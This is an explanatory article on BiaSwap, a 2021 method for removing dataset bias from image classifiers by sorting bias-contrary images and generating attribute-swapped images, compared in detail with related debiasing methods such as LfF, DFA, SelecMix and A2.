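# BiaSwap: removing dataset bias by swapping image attributes (Kim, Lee and Choo, ICCV 2021)

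## The problem: classifiers that learn the wrong attribute

BiaSwap is a method for training image classifiers on data in which an irrelevant feature, such as a colour or a person's gender, almost always accompanies the correct label. Eungyeup Kim, Jihyeon Lee and Jaegul Choo, of KAIST in South Korea, presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2021. The method picks out the training images that seem to break the pattern, uses an image-editing network to make more of them, and trains a new classifier on the enlarged collection. Nobody has to specify the irrelevant feature in advance.

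An image classifier is a program, nowadays nearly always a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until it labels a set of example pictures correctly. Nothing in this procedure specifies which property of a picture should determine the label. In an example from Kim and colleagues, if most of the camels in the training photographs stand in a desert, sand predicts the label about as well as the animal does, and the classifier may then fail on a camel standing on a road. They use the term dataset bias for a strong correlation between the label and an attribute that does not define the class, citing Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). The term implies no moral judgment and can apply to desert sand as well as to gender.

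It is hard to know exactly which cue a network has learned from real photographs, so much of the research uses Colored MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which each digit is given its own colour. In the version BiaSwap uses, most zeros are red, and the experimenter decides how few are blue, green or another colour. The colours in the test set are random, so a classifier that relies on colour instead of shape does badly there. An earlier version, from *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018), gave each digit an average colour and varied the individual images around it, so that less variation meant more bias. The dataset is crude, but *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) still counts it among three standard benchmarks for the problem.

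The essential attribute is the one that every image of a class must have, which for the red zeros is their shape. The biasing attribute is one that most images of the class have but need not, here the colour red. A red zero is a bias-guiding image, and a green zero is a bias-contrary image. Most later authors write "bias-aligned" for bias-guiding, and "bias-conflicting" or sometimes "bias-free" for bias-contrary. A bias-swapped image is an artificial image that combines the content of a bias-guiding image with the biasing attribute of a bias-contrary one, for example the outline of a red zero redrawn in the colour of a green zero.

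### How badly ordinary training fails

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier with no debiasing on a version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the images were bias-guiding, with the digit in its expected colour. It correctly labelled 99.44% of new digits that had their expected colours, but only 32.67% of those in the unbiased test, where colours were random. Even the lower score overstates how well it recognises digits without help from colour, because with ten colours, about one test digit in ten has its expected colour by chance. If the classifier is right on nearly all of those, it is right on only about a quarter of the rest.

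Milder bias does less damage, but unbiased accuracy is still only 79.54% when 5% of the training digits break the colour rule. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) also found low accuracy for ordinary training, measuring 35.34% on their own version of the 99.5% dataset.

Classifiers can learn the wrong attribute because ordinary training lowers the average loss over all the images. The loss for each image is a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. If 199 in 200 images obey the colour rule, the network can remove most of the average loss by reading colour alone. The few exceptions, such as green zeros, barely affect the average, and a large network can memorise them.

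Average accuracy can hide the same failure at test time. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. Only 56 of their 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

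### What was on offer in 2021

Methods for keeping classifiers from learning the wrong attribute differed mainly in how much prior knowledge of the bias they required. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) still sort the field roughly that way in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*.

The most demanding methods need bias labels, which record the value of the biasing attribute for each image. *Learning Not to Learn* trains a second network to predict the colour from the main network's internal features, and trains the main network to produce features from which the colour cannot be predicted. Sagawa and colleagues use bias labels to divide the training set into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and then minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Both methods require someone to notice the bias and then annotate the training set for it.

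Other methods don't need the annotations but assume a particular kind of bias, usually texture, which is hard to label because one would have to list every texture. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, including Choo, 2019) introduces ReBias, which avoids this labelling by using a second, deliberately limited network. Each unit in that network responds only to a small patch of the image, enough to register texture or colour but hardly the shape of a whole object. The main network learns to make predictions that are statistically independent of the limited network's.

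Stylised ImageNet changes the pictures instead. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard network classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, whereas people went by shape about 96% of the time. They then redrew every photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network trained on these pictures went by shape in 81% of its decisions on the mixed images, compared with 22% for the standard network.

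This is the closest earlier approach to BiaSwap, because it also counters bias by altering the training images. But it helps only when the bias is in the texture. Kim and colleagues point out that repainting a face changes the skin texture but not the gender. ReBias has a similar limit, since a network that uses only small patches poorly detects biases that extend beyond them.

Learning from Failure (LfF), the method of Nam and colleagues, makes a much weaker assumption, that the biasing attribute is easier to learn than the essential one. In their experiment on Colored MNIST, the correlation between digit and colour did harm only when the biasing attribute was easier to learn than the target. With 99% bias-guiding images, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.34% on an unbiased test. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, although digit and colour were just as correlated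 and it could have used shape as a shortcut.

When a classifier learned the wrong attribute, its loss on bias-guiding images fell quickly towards zero during training, while its loss on bias-contrary images rose at first and fell only later.

LfF uses that timing to detect images that go against the bias. It trains two networks side by side. The first is a biased classifier, whose loss (generalized cross-entropy) gives extra weight to whatever the network already gets right, so that it settles on the easy attribute. The second is the intended classifier. Each image's weight in the second network's training is the biased network's loss on that image divided by the sum of both networks' losses. To take invented numbers, a green zero with a loss of 3 in the biased network and 1 in the other gets a weight of 0.75. A red zero with losses of 0.01 and 0.5 gets about 0.02, so it has little effect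 on training. On the 99.5% dataset, LfF raised unbiased accuracy from 35.34% to 63.39% in Nam and colleagues' own test, without using bias labels.

### What Kim and colleagues found wanting in LfF

BiaSwap adopts LfF's assumption and its biased classifier but criticises its reweighting. A classifier that has learned the essential attribute should recognise a red zero as easily as a green one. But when LfF was re-run for the paper on the 99.5% version of Colored MNIST, its accuracy on bias-guiding digits was 72.85%, against 99.44% for the vanilla classifier. On bFFHQ, a set of face photographs built for the paper with age as the label and gender as the biasing attribute, LfF's accuracy on bias-guiding images was 59.85%, against 98.60% for the vanilla classifier. There are only two age classes, so random guessing would get 50%.

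The figures in *Learning from Failure* support the same conclusion, which makes a careless re-run by a rival a less likely explanation. When 95% of the training images are bias-guiding, Nam and colleagues report 85.39% accuracy on the unbiased test and 85.77% on its bias-contrary part. One test image in ten is bias-guiding, so accuracy on those images works out to about 82%, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary training by the same calculation.

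The cause is less certain. Kim and colleagues assume that LfF trains the network so heavily on the same few rare images that it never properly fits the common ones. They also write that such methods may teach a network to avoid the biasing attribute rather than learn the essential one. Their results give some support to the second explanation. At three of the four bias levels on Colored MNIST, LfF did worse on digits in their expected colours than on digits in random colours.

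Another problem with relying on rare images is that a network can memorise them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, a companion paper whose authors include all three of BiaSwap's. When they filled half of every training batch with bias-contrary digits, drawn from a dataset where such digits made up 1% of the images, the network scored 67.19% on the unbiased test. The score rose to 77.97% when bias-contrary digits made up only 1% of each batch but came from a dataset where they made up 5% of the images, so that the network saw fewer at a time but a greater variety overall.

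The 77.97% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of six points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the order was the same on a second dataset. Variety seems to matter more than repetition. *BiasEdit* (2026) still names overfitting as the risk of giving more weight to a few bias-conflicting images.

Reweighting cannot add variety to the training set. If the set has only a dozen green zeros, all upright and narrow, giving them more weight will not produce a slanted green zero. But there are slanted zeros among the thousands of red ones, and BiaSwap can use them by changing their colour.

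### Three borrowed tools

BiaSwap uses three existing techniques to recolour a zero or change the gender of a face without anyone specifying that colour or gender is the source of the bias.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn to copy images. The encoder turns an image into a code, a set of numbers that summarises it, and the generator turns the code back into an image. Training penalises any difference between the copy and the original, so the code has to hold the information needed to rebuild the image. One can then edit an image by editing its code. *Swapping Autoencoder for Deep Image Manipulation* (Taesung Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the type that BiaSwap builds on, which splits the code into two parts and can combine parts from different images.

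A recombined image has no original to compare it with, so an adversarial discriminator judges whether it looks real. The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). The discriminator is a separate network that estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated, while the generator is trained to make that estimate wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to police and counterfeiters, whose competition forces both to improve. In the ideal case, training ends when the discriminator can no longer tell real images from generated ones and gives every image a probability of one half.

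The remaining tool is the class activation map, or CAM, which marks the regions of an image that a classifier used for its decision. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed a simple way to compute one in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. The late layers of a typical image network produce a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. To score a class, the network averages each grid over the whole picture, multiplies each average by a weight for that class, and adds up the results. Applying the same weights to the grids themselves and adding them up without averaging gives a map, with the highest values at the places that contributed most to the score. The map highlights the toothbrush in a photograph of someone brushing their teeth, and the chainsaw in one of someone cutting a tree.

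Researchers normally draw such a map to check a classifier they hope is right. Kim and colleagues draw it for a classifier deliberately trained to learn the wrong attribute, to find where in the image that attribute appears. The map shows only a location. On a red zero, it highlights the digit's stroke, which contains both the colour and the shape, so the map can't show which of the two the classifier uses.

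BiaSwap works in three steps. First, it sorts the training images using a bias score that measures how badly each one fits what a biased classifier has learned, and treats the high-scoring images as bias-contrary. Then a swapping autoencoder, guided by the biased classifier's activation maps, combines bias-guiding images with bias-contrary ones to produce bias-swapped images. Finally, BiaSwap trains a new classifier in the ordinary way on the original and bias-swapped images together.

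## Sorting the training images without bias labels

To find the few green zeros among thousands of red ones, BiaSwap first needs a classifier that relies on the bias as heavily as possible.

### Making a classifier biased on purpose

Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, is −log p for an image, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) replaces this with (1 − p^q)/q, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, GCE approaches cross-entropy. Kim and colleagues use q = 0.7.

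The change alters the gradient, which determines how far each image moves the network's weights. The derivative with respect to p is −1/p for cross-entropy and −p^(q−1) for GCE, so the GCE gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. An image with p = 0.9 keeps 0.93 of its cross-entropy gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 0.20.

Difficult images still affect training under GCE, because cross-entropy gives them larger gradients to begin with. The cross-entropy gradient for the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, so it is nine times as large for the difficult image as for the easy one (0.9 against 0.1). GCE reduces this ratio to about two to one (0.18 against 0.09). For an image with p = 0.01, the GCE gradient is only 0.04, less than half that of the easy image. Once the network has learned from the red zeros that red means zero, it gives a green zero a low probability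 of being a zero, so that image does little to correct the association.

Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed GCE in 2018 for training on data in which some labels are wrong. It gives less weight to images whose labels the network assigns a low probability, so the network learns less from mislabeled images. In BiaSwap, GCE gives less weight to the green zeros for the same reason.

### The bias score and its threshold

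BiaSwap then runs every training image through the biased classifier and computes a bias score:

score = |1[prediction correct] − highest class probability|

The first term is 1 if the classifier's prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An image classified correctly with 98% confidence scores 0.02, and one classified correctly with 60% confidence scores 0.40. A wrong prediction scores 0.95 at 95% confidence and 0.30 at 30% confidence. Confident mistakes, such as labeling a green zero as whichever digit is usually green, score highest.

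An image counts as bias-contrary if its score is above the mean score of the training set. The mean is a reasonable threshold when most scores are close to 0 and a few are close to 1. For example, if 1% of the images score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.01, which separates the two groups.

*Supplementary material for BiaSwap* lists one threshold for each dataset. Corrupted CIFAR10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and most images of each kind share one type of damage, such as snow or pixelation. BAR contains photographs of six human actions, each in a typical place. The last column can be calculated from the threshold because the score for a correct answer is 1 minus its confidence.

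| Dataset | Threshold | Confidence a correct image needs to count as bias-guiding |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0358 | 96.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 0.0903 | 91.0% |
| BAR | 0.0232 | 97.7% |
| bFFHQ | 0.008 | 99.2% |

With these thresholds, every misclassified image counts as bias-contrary, however confident the classifier is. When there are ten classes, the highest probability can't be below 0.1, so a wrong answer scores at least 0.1, just above the threshold for Corrupted CIFAR10. The minimum is higher for BAR, which has six classes, and bFFHQ, which has two. A correctly classified image also counts as bias-contrary if the classifier's confidence falls short of the required level. On bFFHQ, this includes an image of a young woman that the classifier labels "young" with 99% confidence.

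The bFFHQ threshold is also a clue to how biased the helper classifier was. It is a mean score of 0.008 over 19,200 training images, or about 154 in total. In the version with 99% bias-guiding images, 192 images break the correlation, so their average score was at most 0.8, even if every other image scored zero. A classifier that went by gender alone would have got all 192 wrong with high confidence, giving scores close to 1, so this one had apparently learned some of them.

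### How accurate the sorting is

For three of the datasets, Kim and colleagues know which images break the correlation, so they can check the sorting and report its precision, recall and F1 score. For the bias-contrary group, precision is the share of flagged images that break the correlation, and recall is the share of correlation-breaking images that the method flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

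| Dataset | Bias-guiding images | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95.0% | 93.55 | 97.09 | 98.43 |
| Colored MNIST | 98.0% | 95.31 | 99.55 | 91.76 |
| Colored MNIST | 99.0% | 94.74 | 97.54 | 92.12 |
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 97.79 | 99.98 | 95.78 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 95.0% | 72.56 | 68.34 | 80.66 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 98.0% | 69.49 | 64.38 | 82.14 |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 99.0% | 66.13 | 60.70 | 87.28 |
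| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 99.5% | 63.64 | 58.61 | 87.09 |
| bFFHQ | 99.0% | 67.70 | 65.52 | 70.62 |

The first row contains an error. With that precision and recall, the average F1 would have to be about 97.7, not 93.55, whatever the results for the two groups. The recall of 98.43 may be a misprint, since a value between 90% and 91% would fit.

More importantly, each figure is the average of the scores for the bias-guiding and bias-contrary groups, so it can hide poor results on the rare bias-contrary group, which is the one BiaSwap needs. In the 99.5% version of Corrupted CIFAR10, bias-contrary images are so scarce that precision on the bias-guiding group must be close to 100%. For the average to be 58.61%, precision on the bias-contrary group has to be about 17%, which means that roughly five out of six images the method labels bias-contrary are actually bias-guiding.

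This calculation assumes that the scores come from images in the same proportions as the training set. The supplement says they come from the unbiased test set, but they cannot have. In an unbiased test set with ten classes, about one image in ten is bias-guiding, so a recall of 87.09% would mean an average precision of at least 65%, which is higher than the reported value. With the training proportions, the reported precision and recall imply an F1 of 63.63, and the table gives 63.64. The other three Corrupted CIFAR10 rows and the bFFHQ row fit the training proportions just as closely.

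Results for the two groups can therefore be calculated separately. Out of every 10,000 images in the 99.5% version of Corrupted CIFAR10, 50 break the correlation. The method finds about 38 of them and wrongly flags about 180 others. On bFFHQ, precision for the bias-contrary group is about 32% and recall is about 42%. If the scores are for the training set, the method finds about 81 of the 192 young men and old women and wrongly flags about 175 young women and old men.

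Kim and colleagues call the sorting "reasonable", which is fair for Colored MNIST. At the 99.5% level, nearly every image the method flags there is a real exception, and it finds about 92% of the exceptions. On faces, it misses more than half of them. False alarms also matter, because BiaSwap copies attributes from the flagged images. If it mistakes an ordinary young woman for an exception and transfers her appearance to another young woman, it produces another bias-guiding face.

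### Sorting when every image follows the pattern

BAR has no bias labels, and its creators selected only typical combinations for the training set, such as climbers on rock walls. Strictly speaking, the training set therefore has no bias-contrary images. A threshold at the mean score still divides the images unless all the scores are equal. Kim and colleagues argue that this split is useful because some images follow the bias less closely than others.

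The examples in the supplement partly support this. Most climbers in the training set are on rough brown rock, and the flagged photographs show climbers against a large area of sky or on rock of another colour. Among the divers, the method flagged unusual poses and some black-and-white photographs. A black-and-white picture of a diver underwater is unlike the other pictures, but it doesn't contradict the link between diving and water. The score measures how difficult an image is for the biased classifier, and an image can be difficult for many reasons.

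### When difficult does not mean unbiased

A wrong label is another such reason. If someone has labelled a red zero as a seven, the biased classifier confidently predicts "zero" from the colour, and the image gets a score close to 1. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that such mistakes are hard to tell apart from real exceptions. They tested *SelecMix*, their method of blending pairs of training images to counter bias, on datasets where only 1% of the images were bias-contrary and between 0.5% and 5% had been given random labels. At the upper end, the corrupted labels far outnumbered the exceptions. SelecMix held up better than the methods they compared it with, which did not include BiaSwap.

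The mislabelled zero might harm BiaSwap less than LfF. LfF would give it extra weight and so teach the network the wrong label more firmly. BiaSwap takes only the biasing attribute from a flagged image, here the colour red, which is useful to give to a seven. Kim and colleagues did not test BiaSwap with noisy labels.

The more basic assumption is that the biasing attribute is easier to learn than the essential one. Hwang and colleagues also rely on this assumption, and they acknowledge that it may be false for a given dataset, that they know of no way to tell in advance, and that in the worst case their method could make a classifier more dependent on the bias. They also note that their own benchmarks satisfy the assumption by construction, so good results on them are little evidence of how often it holds elsewhere. Three of the four datasets in the BiaSwap paper (Colored MNIST, Corrupted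 CIFAR10 and bFFHQ) also satisfy it by construction.

An experiment in the appendix of *SelecMix* suggests that the worry is justified. It uses UTKFace, a collection of face photographs with labels for age, gender and race, and for some pairs of attributes it swaps which one is the label and which is the bias. When gender was the label and age the bias, LfF scored 67.93% on the unbiased test, against 74.09% for ordinary training. With the roles reversed, it scored 84.90% against 92.00%. Gender can't be both easier and harder to learn than age, so the assumption must fail in at least one of the two cases. LfF also did worse than ordinary training on both pairings of race and gender. This is indirect evidence against BiaSwap, which uses the same kind of biased classifier but was not tested.

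### Building a better biased classifier

Even where the assumption holds, GCE may not make the helper biased enough. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, another paper from Choo's group, examined the helper that LfF trains with GCE. They tested it on images of young men and old women from bFFHQ. A classifier that relied only on gender would get all of these wrong, but the helper got 55.84% right, so it had learned something about age from the few bias-contrary images in the training set.

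To see how much this matters, they removed bias-contrary images from the helper's training set by hand. They left the main classifier's data unchanged and trained the helper with ordinary cross-entropy. LfF scored 62.10% on bFFHQ with all of those images present and 79.36% with only a fifth of them left. When they also removed four fifths of the bias-guiding images, the score fell to 69.12%, so the helper needs plenty of those too.

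Without bias labels, the filtering has to be automatic, so Lee and colleagues train five classifiers with GCE from different random starting points. Each trains for only 1,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for the main training. A classifier flags an image if it gives the correct label a probability below 0.99, and the helper does not train on images flagged by at least three of the five. BiaSwap's rule for bFFHQ is equivalent to the same probability test with a cutoff of 0.992, but the short training and the vote are new.

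The vote is useful because gender shows in several features, and each classifier picks up only some of them. One of the five classifiers had an activation map that covered 98% of the lip area but only 4% of the hair. Another classifier's map covered 74% of the eyebrows and 18% of the lips.

On the version of bFFHQ with 192 bias-contrary images, the filter removed about three quarters of those images, and LfF's accuracy rose from 69.24% to 75.08%. On a set of dog and cat photographs biased by fur colour, accuracy rose from 71.72% to 81.52%. GCE contributed to these gains, since training the five classifiers with ordinary cross-entropy gave only 70.90% and 71.84%, respectively. The exact cutoff mattered less, as every value tested on bFFHQ between 0.9 and 0.999 improved on plain LfF.

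Kim, Lee and Choo also put 14 bias-contrary photographs into a rebuilt BAR training set of 1,775 images, which allows a check of the sorting there. On average, about half of the 14 got past the filter.

BiaSwap could not simply adopt this filter. On bFFHQ, the filter discards about 145 real exceptions, but also nearly 8% of the bias-guiding images, or almost 1,500 faces. Losing those faces hardly hurts the helper, which still has more than 17,000 typical faces to learn from. But BiaSwap would take its new attributes from the discarded images, and fewer than one in ten of those is a real exception.

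Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, avoid filtering. They argue that a helper soon memorises the rare exceptions in its training set, after which its loss no longer identifies them. They therefore train their helper only on artificial images. To make these, they train a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, to produce images of each class. When at least 95% of a class follows the bias, the generated images mostly follow it too. They train the helper on 1,000 of these images per class, then run it on the real ones. In one version of the method, a real image counts as bias-contrary if the helper gets it wrong and its loss is more than three standard deviations above the mean, a much stricter test than BiaSwap's.

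Ciranni and colleagues report that the helper's mistakes identify bias-guiding and bias-contrary images with 96% accuracy on bFFHQ and 89% on Waterbirds, the set of birds on pasted backgrounds. If these are plain accuracies over the training images, labeling every image bias-guiding would do better. It would score 99.5% on their version of bFFHQ and 95% on Waterbirds, because those are the shares of bias-guiding images in the two datasets.

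The results for the final classifier are better evidence. Accuracy on bias-contrary faces was 70.93% with LfF's weighting formula and the new helper, compared with 62.97% for LfF itself. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 78.00% to 91.56%, close to the 91.40% of Sagawa and colleagues' method, which uses bias labels. Some of the gain may come from the helper's different architecture and its pretraining on ImageNet. The method also did not reduce accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10, which has no deliberate bias. The version with the stricter test scored 84.16%, compared with 83.26% for ordinary training.

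Training the generator on bFFHQ took about 14 hours on one graphics processor, even with the pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Ciranni and colleagues, who presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, expect poorer images from very small datasets. The method also still needs the bias to be easy to learn. If every woman in the artificial images is young and every man is old, the helper can learn either age or gender, and it will find the right exceptions only if it learns gender.

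## Generating the swapped images and retraining

Suppose BiaSwap has sorted a photograph of a young woman into the bias-guiding group and one of a young man into the bias-contrary group. It then uses the pair to generate a picture with the content of her photograph and his gender. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the woman is smiling and wearing sunglasses, and so is the man in the generated picture.

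### Combining two faces

The swapping autoencoder's encoder turns each photograph into a content code, which mostly describes the layout, and a style code, which mostly describes colour and texture. The generator then builds a picture from the content code of the woman's photograph and the style code of the man's. The networks are trained to do this with four losses. In the table, x is any training image with codes c and s, x₁ is the woman's photograph, x₂ is the man's, G is the generator, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a picture is real.

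| What the loss checks | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a copy | ‖x − G(c, s)‖² |
| Realism of a copy | −log D(G(c, s)) |
| Realism of a swap | −log D(G(c₁, s₂)) |
| Style of a swap | −log D_patch(patch of G(c₁, s₂), patches of x₂) |

The autoencoder could satisfy the first three losses without swapping anything. It could store everything in the content code, ignore the style code and return the image of the woman unchanged, which would be both an accurate copy and a realistic picture.

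The fourth loss, patch co-occurrence, rules this out. A second discriminator compares a small patch of the generated picture with several patches of the man's photograph, and the loss is high when their styles don't match. Because this discriminator receives only patches, it can compare skin texture or hair colour but not the arrangement of a whole face. All four losses have a weight of 1.

No loss compares the swapped image with the woman's photograph. The swapped image keeps her smile only because her content code contains it and the generator has learned to rebuild images from such codes.

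### Aiming the patches at the bias

The original swapping autoencoder takes its patches from random places, so it transfers the general look of the man's photograph, which may include the background. BiaSwap takes more of them from the places where the biased classifier finds its evidence. It first computes a class activation map, which gives each location (x, y) a score:

I(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

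Here fₖ(x, y) is how strongly visual pattern k appears at that location, and wₖ is the weight of that pattern for the class. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities of choosing a patch there:

P(x, y) = exp(I(x, y)/τ) / Σ exp(I(x′, y′)/τ)

The sum runs over all locations, and τ is a setting called the temperature. If a picture had only two locations, scored 20 and 0, then with τ = 1 the first would have a probability of 0.999999998, and the discriminator would almost never receive the second. With τ = 10, the scores would become 2 and 0, and the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. BiaSwap uses a temperature of 10 for this reason, according to *Supplementary material for BiaSwap*.

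BiaSwap chooses patches this way from both the man's photograph and the generated picture. The biased classifier stays fixed while the autoencoder trains. The map affects only where the discriminator compares styles, so the generator can still change other parts of the picture as long as the result looks real.

An activation map is computed for a particular class, and Kim and colleagues don't specify which class they use. The choice could matter for the young man, whom the biased classifier probably labels "old". The map for "old" should mark his masculine features, while the map for "young" would mark whatever features raised his score for "young".

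The paper also doesn't explain how to compute the maps it shows for Colored MNIST, which follow the coloured strokes of the digits. The biased classifier for the digits is a fully connected network with three hidden layers, so it has no grids of pattern locations from which to build a map.

### Training the new classifier

Once the autoencoder is trained, BiaSwap generates the swapped images and adds them to the training set. Each swapped image keeps the label of the photograph that supplied its content, in this case "young". A new classifier then trains on the enlarged set for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with ordinary cross-entropy.

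How much the new data can help depends on how many images BiaSwap generates, which Kim and colleagues describe only as "reasonable amounts". Suppose it generated one from each of the roughly 19,000 bias-guiding faces in bFFHQ. Only about a third of the images that the sorting flags on bFFHQ are real exceptions to the correlation, so with partners drawn at random from the flagged group, even a perfect generator would raise the share of exceptions only from 1% to about 16%. If every swap changed the gender, exceptions would make up about half of the enlarged set.

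The paper also leaves open whether the two images in a pair must have the same label. Its examples suggest that they must, since it describes using an image of a young man to change one of a young woman, and an image of one car to change one of another. With faces, the labels would have to match, because the exceptions in the "old" class are women, and giving a young woman an old woman's gender would change nothing. The formulas for the losses don't settle the question, because they draw both images from the whole training set, without even requiring one from each group.

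### What the sorting and the map contribute

Kim and colleagues tested the two main additions by removing each in turn. Most pairs consist of two bias-guiding images without the sorting, and the patches come from random places if the map is removed. The table gives the accuracy on the unbiased test, in percent, from the supplement.

| Version | Colored MNIST | bFFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Without sorting | 43.04 | 45.0 |
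| Without map-guided patches | 84.16 | 51.2 |
| Full BiaSwap | 86.03 | 58.87 |

The bFFHQ column seems to be mislabeled. The main paper gives 58.87% accuracy on bias-contrary faces alone and 78.98% on the unbiased test, in which half the faces follow the bias.

The 86.03% for Colored MNIST matches none of the four scores in the main results, which range from 83.74% to 90.85% depending on the level of bias. The supplement doesn't state which level the ablation used, so we can't tell whether BiaSwap without sorting did better or worse than ordinary training, which scored 48.76% with 99% bias-guiding images and 32.67% with 99.5%.

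On the digits, nearly all the benefit comes from the sorting. Performance drops by 43 points without it, but by only two without the map. The map probably matters little because a digit's colour appears all along its stroke, so almost any patch that contains part of the digit also contains the colour.

Sorting alone barely helps on the faces. BiaSwap without the map gets 51.2% of the bias-contrary faces right, compared with 51.03% for an ordinary classifier. Adding the map raises this to 58.87%, or about 77 more correct answers on roughly 1,000 test faces. Kim and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between runs. In the companion paper by Lee and colleagues, ordinary training on a version of bFFHQ with half as many exceptions had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over three runs. The gain from the map is therefore probably more than chance, but one run is weak evidence for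 the component that the face results depend on.

The 45.0% without sorting is lower than for ordinary training, so adding the wrong images seems to do harm. An, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A2*, found the same with simple cropping and rotation. On Colored MNIST with 99.5% bias-guiding images, accuracy on bias-contrary digits fell from 33.36% to 24.89% when they added altered copies of only the bias-guiding digits. It rose to 37.07% when they added altered copies of only the bias-contrary digits.

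### Gender and age in the same face

The map of a face can't by itself separate gender from age, because both are visible in many of the same places, just as the map of a red zero can't separate colour from shape. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2023) made similar maps for an ordinary classifier trained on bFFHQ and found that it relied on features such as men's beards and women's hair, which can also show age, for instance by turning grey. The maps are also coarse. In its standard form, ResNet-18, the network BiaSwap uses for faces, reduces a 128-pixel photograph to a four-by-four grid, so a single cell can easily include both a beard and the wrinkles around a mouth.

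If both people in a pair are young, the label will still be correct even when some signs of age are transferred along with gender. But the new pictures will be less varied if the signs of youth come from the few young men instead of from the many different young faces in the bias-guiding group, which BiaSwap is supposed to borrow.

Kim and colleagues judged the swapped faces by eye and did not measure how often the gender changed or the age stayed the same. Jung and colleagues measured such changes for their own image translator, using one classifier for the bias and another for the class, both trained on unbiased data. On Colored MNIST, the translated digits quickly took on the colour of the target class but not its shape. On faces, the difference between the change in bias and the change in class was relatively small, which suggests that apparent age changed along with gender. Their translator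 works differently from BiaSwap, so this is only indirect evidence that BiaSwap has the same problem.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that translating the bias perfectly remains difficult, particularly when a dataset has few training images or combines several biasing attributes in complex ways.

### Other ways to supply the missing examples

Later methods address the same shortage of bias-contrary images, and several do so without generating images. Disentangled feature augmentation (DFA), the method in Lee and colleagues' companion paper, swaps a network's internal features instead of pixels. One encoder learns each image's biasing attribute and is trained with generalized cross-entropy. Another learns the essential attribute, using LfF's weights to emphasize difficult images. DFA then shuffles the biasing features among the images in each training batch.

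If most zeros are red and most ones are yellow, swapping features can combine the shape of a red zero with the colour of a yellow one. Both images follow the bias, so the swap doesn't need a rare green zero. The result doesn't have to look realistic because it exists only as numbers inside the network. Lee and colleagues swapped features because they thought changes to the images themselves were too limited to texture, although the examples they criticised did not include BiaSwap.

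DFA needs the two kinds of feature to be reasonably separate before it mixes them, so it starts swapping only after 10,000 training steps. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-contrary images, swapping from the start reduced accuracy from 81.73% to 72.29%, slightly below the 74.03% reached without any swapping.

Hwang and colleagues consider both generators and separated features hard to tune and to apply to real data, so SelecMix blends existing images pixel by pixel. A helper network, trained to rely on the attribute that is easiest to learn, measures how similar two images are in their bias. For each image, SelecMix picks a partner from the batch that has either the same label and the least similar bias, or a different label and the most similar bias. The partner makes up at least half of the blend and supplies its label.

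A red zero might therefore be blended with a green zero labelled "zero", or with a red seven labelled "seven". In either case, colour becomes a poor predictor of the label. These blends don't look like real photographs, but making them doesn't require an image generator.

An and colleagues keep BiaSwap's generator but use far fewer bias-contrary images. They select the ten training images on which a biased classifier has the highest loss. On a version of bFFHQ with 99.5% bias-guiding images, 60% of the selected images were actually bias-contrary. That is about twice the share among the images BiaSwap flags on its own version of bFFHQ, which is less biased.

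They then train StyleGAN2, a network that generates images from random codes, on the biased dataset and adapt a copy of it to the selected images. An extra loss keeps the similarities between the copy's images close to those between the original generator's images, so that the copy doesn't keep producing the same few images. To translate a bias-guiding photograph, A2 finds a code from which the original generator can reproduce it and gives that code to the adapted copy.

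The resulting image can mix the biases of several selected images. On Corrupted CIFAR10, A2 sometimes applied all their types of damage at once, making the object hard to recognise. An and colleagues compare A2 with ordinary training, LfF and DFA, but do not test or cite BiaSwap.

BiaSwap, LfF and DFA all assume that the training set contains enough bias-contrary images and that the method can identify them. Jung and colleagues object to this more basic assumption. BAR has no such images, so BiaSwap could take attributes only from the less typical photographs.

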